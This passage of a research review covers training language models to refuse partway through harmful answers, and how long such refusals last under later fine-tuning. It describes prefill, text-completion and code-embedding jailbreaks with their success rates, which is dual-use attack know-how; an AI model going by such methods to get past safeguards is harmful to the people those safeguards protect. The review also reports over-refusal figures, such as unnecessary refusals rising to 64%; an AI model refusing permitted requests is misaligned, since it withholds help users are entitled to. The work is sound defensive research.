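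This argument doesn't show that late refusals are hard to learn. The standard loss weights every token equally, and during training the model predicts each token from the real preceding tokens instead of its own output. A surprising token at position 200 can therefore produce a large gradient. When Qi and colleagues measured gradients while training a model to stop refusing, the largest were at the first few tokens, where the loss was also highest. The difficulty of predicting those tokens would explain the large gradients at least as well as their position would.

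Bach and colleagues' measurements show where training changed a model, but not why. They counted how many candidates for the next token were "base-favoured", meaning that the base model gave them a higher probability than the chat model did. After harmful openings, they found about 45 at early positions and 35 later, compared with 30 and 25 in harmless answers. They interpret these tokens as a sign of incomplete safety training. But probabilities sum to one, so any two models that disagree must each favour some tokens. The count was also highest at the start of the answer, where safety training had changed the model most. Some of the differences may have nothing to do with safety, because most of the tokens were punctuation or formatting and the base model was from the Llama 3.1 release, while the chat model was from Llama 3.

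A lack of examples is the simpler explanation, and it predicts that adding examples of late refusals should help.

### Practising the switch

Qi and colleagues tested this with 256 sets of three texts: a harmful request x, a harmful answer h and a refusal r. Each training text consists of the request, the first k tokens of the harmful answer, and then the refusal. In a typical example, the harmful answer stops after a few words of instructions, and "I cannot fulfill your request" follows without a full stop in between.

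They mixed these examples with harmless requests x′, paired with the model's original answers y′, and minimised

α · average of [−log P(r | x, h_1 ... h_k)] + (1 − α) · average of [−log P(y′ | x′)]

with α = 0.2. In half of the cases k was 0, which gives an ordinary refusal. In the other half, they drew k at random from 1 to 100. The loss never rewards the model for writing the harmful tokens, only for refusing after them.

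They applied this training to Llama-2-7B-Chat, which already refused nearly all plain harmful requests. The table shows how often the model gave a harmful answer after a prefill.

| Prefill depth | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 10 tokens | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| 20 tokens | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |

The chat model's predictions also moved much further from the base model's at later positions in harmful answers. Its general helpfulness hardly changed. A judge preferred its answers to an older OpenAI model's 49.5% of the time, compared with 51.8% before.

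In this method, each example contains only one switch from complying to refusing. Yuan and colleagues' Decoupled Refusal Training adds a second term that teaches the switch at every position in the harmful answer:

−log P(r | x, h_1 ... h_k) − Σ_t log P("sorry" | x, h_1 ... h_{t-1})

Here t runs over all the tokens of the harmful answer h. A 200-token answer gives the model 200 chances to learn that "sorry" could come next, including mid-sentence. This directly raises the chance of turning back at each token, which the earlier model of recovery also calls h.

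Yuan and colleagues trained Llama 3 and Mistral base models on 3,000 harmful instructions and 60,000 ordinary examples. They tested the parts of the loss separately on the 70-billion-parameter Llama. The table shows the success rates of two attacks. One removes the chat format and presents the request as a text to complete, which is similar to a prefill. The other hides the request in a programming task, so the harm becomes apparent only partway through.

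| Training | Text to complete | Programming task |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | 95% | 86% |
| With refusals after harmful openings | 25% | 88% |
| With "sorry" at every position | 5% | 28% |
| With both | 4% | 21.5% |

Training on refusals that follow harmful openings helped greatly against the attack that resembled them but not at all against the programming task. Training at every position helped against both. In models trained at every position, 22.3% of answers contained a refusal token after the 30th position.

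A late refusal is of little use if the model has already given the harmful information. Yuan and colleagues therefore rescored the answers, counting any that contained a harmful step as a failure, even if an apology followed. The average success rate over six attacks rose only from 8.8% to 9.5%, so the model usually stopped before it had revealed much.

### Learning from comparisons

Preference training can also teach recovery if the answer pairs include examples of it. Yuan and colleagues tried direct preference optimization on their own data, with a complete refusal as the better answer and a complete harmful answer as the worse one. Neither answer showed a refusal following harmful text, and the text-completion attack still succeeded 85% of the time.

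Xu and colleagues built a dataset of comparisons, C2-Syn, to fill this gap. They took 50,000 harmful requests with harmful answers and cut each answer at punctuation marks roughly one, two, three and four fifths of the way through. After each cut, they added a short phrase that begins a correction and let Llama2-Chat finish it. Three people checked 200 of the results and judged 98% to be successful corrections. Including a complete refusal and the full harmful answer, each request then had six answers, which Xu and colleagues ranked:

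refusal > correction after 1/5 > after 2/5 > after 3/5 > after 4/5 > no correction

Six answers form 15 pairs, so the dataset contains 750,000 comparisons. For each pair, with y⁺ as the better answer and y⁻ as the worse one, training minimises

−log σ(β [log (P(y⁺ | x) / P_ref(y⁺ | x)) − log (P(y⁻ | x) / P_ref(y⁻ | x))])

P_ref is the model before training, β sets the strength, and σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1.

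When two answers share a beginning, the terms for the shared tokens cancel in this formula. A pair of "correction after 4/5" and "no correction" therefore produces no learning signal until the answers diverge, four fifths of the way through. Of the 15 pairs for each request, five diverge at the first token and the other ten at one of the cuts, so the ranking moves the learning signal deeper into the answer.

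On C2-Eval, Llama2-Chat corrected itself in 83% of continuations on average, up from 62%, and Qwen2-7B in 87%, up from 85%. This was a fairly easy test of generalisation, because the requests in C2-Syn and C2-Eval come from the same public collection. The effect on other attacks varied. The success rate against Llama2-Chat fell from 71% to 39% for an attack that appends an optimised string of characters to the request, but only from 54% to 52% for another automated attack.

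Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, find a different weakness in direct preference optimization. If r_s and r_h are the factors by which training has changed the probabilities of the safe and harmful answers, the formula scales each update by

r_h^β / (r_s^β + r_h^β)

This weight starts at 0.5. If β is 0.1 and each token of a 100-token harmful answer becomes about a quarter less probable, the weight falls to about 0.05, even when the refusal has not become any more probable. Training then nearly stops because the model has become less likely to give that one harmful answer, but it may still not refuse.

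Zhao and colleagues replace the comparison with two separate objectives. One makes the refusal more probable after a harmful opening of random length, as in Qi and colleagues' method, and doesn't weaken as the harmful answer becomes less likely. The other makes the harmful answer less probable:

−log P(r | x, h_1 ... h_k) − (2/β) log σ(−β log (P(h | x) / P_ref(h | x)))

A second version gives each refusal token its own weight:

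w_t = (P*(r_t | ...) / P_ref(r_t | ...))^(1/τ)

P* comes from a model that already has strong safety training, and τ controls how much the weights vary. With τ = 1, a word that opens a refusal might have a probability of 0.6 under P* and 0.06 under P_ref, which gives it a weight of 10. A word that both models find equally likely gets a weight of 1. Training therefore focuses more on the tokens that determine whether the model refuses than on how it phrases the rest. Zhao and colleagues report large reductions in successful prefill attacks on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B.

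Bach and colleagues instead compare the chat model with its base model. Their first method needs no training. It lowers the scores of tokens the base model favours, in proportion to the difference between the two models. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the rate of harmful answers after a four-token prefill fell from 47.5% to 0.2%. Exaggerating the differences from safety training was enough to bring back safe answers, which suggests that some pull toward safety survives the first few harmful tokens but is normally too weak to change the answer. This is consistent with the small learned pull that Kwon found in a different model, though four tokens is a very short prefill.

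Running two models at once is expensive, so Bach and colleagues trained the effect into a single model. The model learns to imitate a teacher whose scores are

1.2 × chat model's score − 0.2 × base model's score

and a penalty discourages large scores for the 100 most base-favoured tokens in harmful answers. These are the rates of harmful answers after full harmful openings:

| Model | Before | After |
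|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 23.0% | 0.5% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 90.1% | 14.8% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 85.9% | 44.3% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 96.1% | 16.4% |

On Llama 2, Qi and colleagues' simpler method did almost as well, at 0.8%. The result can depend a lot on the starting model. Among the other models, the same procedure removed nearly all of the harmful answers in one and only about half in another.

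### Practice on the model's own mistakes

All these methods leave the harmful opening in place. *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety* (2024) instead trains the model to produce a special token when its answer has become unsafe. The software then discards the text so far, and the model starts again. This removes the disturbance, so the model can refuse from the first word, as it ordinarily would. It still has to recognise partway through that its answer is unsafe, but it no longer has to refuse in the middle of a compliant answer.

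Reinforcement learning can train reasoning models to recover by rewarding a safe final answer without prescribing the words that lead to it. *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking* (2025) introduced a method called RECAP, which starts some training attempts from flawed reasoning written by another model. This reasoning leads toward complying with harmful requests or refusing harmless ones, so the model learns to recover from both mistakes.

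Zhang and colleagues argue that prepared openings cover too few of the mistakes a model actually makes. In their method, Self-ReSET, a monitoring model reads the reasoning during training. When it flags two consecutive tokens as unsafe, the software cuts the reasoning at the first one and stores the fragment. Later attempts start from stored fragments. The model receives a reward of 1 for a safe answer to a harmful request or a helpful answer to a harmless one, and 0 otherwise. The store holds only 256 fragments and drops the oldest first, so the model keeps practising on its recent mistakes.

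To compare the methods, Zhang and colleagues built their own version of RECAP and tried the same kind of reinforcement learning without flawed openings. The table shows how often the final answer was safe after 500 tokens of unsafe reasoning.

| Training | Distilled Qwen, 7 billion | Distilled Llama, 8 billion | Qwen3, 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.4% | 9.8% | 6.6% |
| Reinforcement learning, no flawed openings | 13.0% | 22.0% | 43.4% |
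| RECAP | 19.8% | 45.5% | 40.6% |
| Self-ReSET | 45.0% | 65.0% | 83.0% |

Qwen3 became much better at recovering even without being trained on flawed openings. A likely reason is that its own reasoning sometimes went wrong during training, and the attempts that recovered earned a reward. A chat model that refuses from the first word doesn't get practice at recovering.

### A general pull or a response to familiar openings

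These successes could come from a general pull toward refusal, or from the model learning to react to openings like those in its training data. Testing it on unfamiliar openings can distinguish between these explanations.

Qi and colleagues' prefill tests went no deeper than 40 tokens, well within the range they had used in training. *Any-Depth Alignment* reports a harder test, with 500-token prefills. A deeply aligned version of Gemma-2-9B-it, meaning one trained to refuse partway through harmful answers, refused 47% to 61% of the time, depending on the set of requests. The same model without this training almost never refused. Training can therefore make refusal more likely even far into an answer, but it was less effective than inserting a new assistant header.

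Qi and colleagues' training also helped against attacks that don't use a prefill. On one set of requests, attacks that varied the sampling settings to find harmful answers succeeded 55% of the time before the training and 11% after it. The model wrote the openings of these answers itself, and they would have varied from answer to answer, which suggests that it had learned to recover from more than a few fixed phrases.

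Kim and colleagues got a much worse result with incomplete prompts. They fine-tuned a Llama 3 model to refuse abruptly after three kinds of unfinished sentence. The model improved substantially on sentences that announce a method, but barely changed on the other two. Among the kinds it was not trained on, it clearly improved only on sentences that set up a list of steps, and most of the others became more likely to lead to harmful text. The training reduced harmful responses more for complete questions than for the incomplete prompts it was supposed to fix.

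Kim and colleagues think the model learned a shortcut, which is to treat phrases that announce a method as a warning sign. Phrases such as "for example" appear in too much harmless text to work that way. They add that abrupt refusals conflict with the model's tendency to write coherent sentences.

The same kind of training increased harmful outputs in Qwen3-4B. Kim and colleagues suggest that forcing explicit refusals interfered with this model's tendency to reinterpret harmful requests as harmless ones. Training that helps one model recover can therefore weaken a different safe response in another.

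The variety of training examples may explain why Qi and colleagues succeeded and Kim and colleagues failed. Qi and colleagues cut harmful answers at random points, so the model saw many different texts before a refusal, and their content was the most reliable cue to refuse. Kim and colleagues used a few set phrases, which the model could easily use as the cue instead. The studies also differ in their models, prompts and training, so an experiment that changed only the number of openings would test this explanation better.

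Familiarity doesn't fully explain the results of the reasoning experiments either. In Zhang and colleagues' version of RECAP, the distilled Llama model gained 24 percentage points over reinforcement learning without flawed openings, the distilled Qwen model gained seven, and Qwen3 lost three. The flawed reasoning came from the distilled Qwen model, so that model should have gained the most if familiarity were all that mattered.

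Even after training, models often fail to recover from subtler mistakes. Zhang and colleagues tested the two distilled models on reasoning that gradually makes a harmful request seem less serious. Before training, neither model gave a safe answer. After Self-ReSET, the Qwen model answered safely 23.5% of the time and the Llama model 37%, compared with 2% and 10.5% after RECAP. Both had recovered far more often from their own unsafe reasoning, so the skill only partly carried over to this test.

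Yuan and colleagues also checked whether an attacker could exploit their method's reliance on the word "sorry". They prefilled the model's answers with a refusal followed by an offer to help anyway. The model stayed safe on every request they tried, so it had not simply learned that one apology makes an answer safe.

Bach and colleagues found signs that better recovery can involve more than a stock phrase. They prefilled Qwen3-8B's answers to 384 harmful requests and looked for explicit reasoning about safety. Before their training, 145 answers contained such reasoning, but only nine of those were safe. The reasoning tended to appear after the harmful content, too late to help. After the training, 231 answers contained it, and 196 of those were safe.

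Similar recovery rates may come from different mechanisms. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) compared supervised fine-tuning, fine-tuning on reasoning that justifies each safety decision, and a form of preference training. Across three models, the reasoning-based training led the network to compute refusal in a distinct way. No method could at once spread refusal over many components, preserve the model's general abilities and keep its behaviour easy to correct with small edits. Two models that recover equally often in one test could therefore respond differently to a new disturbance.

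### More unnecessary refusals

A model that learns to refuse at any point in a response may also refuse when it shouldn't. Decoupled Refusal Training raised unnecessary refusals of harmless XSTest requests from 18.8% to 64.0%. Yuan and colleagues then added 200 XSTest examples to the training data and tested the model on the rest. Unnecessary refusals fell to 18.0%, while the average attack success rate rose from 8.8% to 13.2%. Because the added examples came from the same collection as the test, they may help less with other borderline requests.

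*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) traces unnecessary refusals to the cues that a model learns to associate with refusing. Harmful training requests also contain harmless words and phrases, and safety training can link those to refusal too. This may be a particular problem when a model is trained to refuse at every position in a harmful answer, because most tokens in the answer are ordinary words. If the model learns that "sorry" can follow any of them, it also needs harmless examples to learn when not to refuse.

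Rewarding helpful answers during training seems to avoid much of the increase in unnecessary refusals. After Self-ReSET, the distilled Qwen model answered 96.4% of harmless XSTest requests, up from 91.2%, and the distilled Llama model answered 98.4%, up from 96.4%. Qwen3's rate fell slightly, from 98.8% to 96.4%. Supervised training on about 1,000 examples of safe reasoning reduced the rate to between 73.6% and 87.6% in the same three models. Models can therefore recover better without refusing many more harmless requests, but a study that reports only attack success rates can miss a large increase in these refusals.

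### How long the training lasts

Later fine-tuning can undo refusal, even when the new training data are harmless. Qi and colleagues found that their recovery training made Llama-2-7B-Chat more resistant to this, though the model remained vulnerable to fine-tuning on harmful data. The deeply aligned Gemma model quickly lost the ability to refuse partway through an answer, but this is consistent with their finding because a model can lose that ability and still refuse from the first word.

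One way to protect refusals is to limit how much fine-tuning can change the start of an answer. Qi and colleagues multiply the usual update at each token by

2σ(β_t [log P_original(y_t | ...) − log P_new(y_t | ...)])

This factor is 1 when the new and original models give the token the same probability, and it falls as the new model makes the token more probable. β_t is 2 for the second to fifth tokens and 0.1 for later tokens. If a token has become about seven times as probable, the factor is only 0.04 at the second token but still 0.9 at the sixth. After fine-tuning on a harmless summarisation task, Llama-2-7B-Chat gave harmful answers to 3.2% of harmful requests with this limit and 23.4% without it. Its summaries were almost as good with the limit as without it. The method preserves the refusals a model already gives at the start, but it doesn't teach the model to recover later.

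*Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) also focuses on the start of the answer. Harmful fine-tuning made models that write code less likely to open with a refusal, and the paper's training-time defence restored 63% to 83% of the lost probability across five models.

Refusal can also return quickly after fine-tuning has weakened it. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) reports that 10 safety examples were enough to eliminate harmful answers after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, and that 50 were enough after fine-tuning on 5,000. Adding a fixed prefix, without changing the weights, reduced harmful answers from 86% to 35% in one version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and from 60% to 2% in another. The paper concludes that harmless fine-tuning doesn't erase what the model learned about safety.

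The quick return may mean that some earlier safety training survived, but checking this requires a comparison with a base model given the same 10 or 50 examples. If the base model learned to refuse just as quickly, the speed wouldn't show that any safety training had survived. The prefix result has a similar weakness, since an apologetic opening also makes base models refuse. Both kinds of return differ from recovery within an answer because they depend on someone retraining or prompting the model.

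In *Learning from Mistakes*, Sorokoletova, Giarrusso and colleagues (2026) looked at whether a model recovers within a conversation, without retraining. They asked 48 master's students to attack Minerva-7B, a language model trained largely on Italian text, and analysed 597 of the conversations. An automated safety classifier flagged at least one unsafe reply in 202 of them. In 87 of those 202, the model later gave a safe reply, after an average of 1.6 unsafe turns. The safe behaviour then lasted 3.7 turns on average, and at least 19 of the 87 conversations became unsafe again.

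These figures are rough. The classifier agreed with the researchers' own labels for 77% of conversations, and a larger version of it found recoveries in only 66 conversations. Students tended to move on once an attack had worked, which gave the model less chance to recover. But some apparent recoveries followed a harmless message from the student, so the model may have had nothing left to refuse. Each reply also began after a new assistant header, where models refuse most readily, so a safe reply in the next turn is much weaker evidence of a pull toward refusal than a return to refusal in the middle of an answer.
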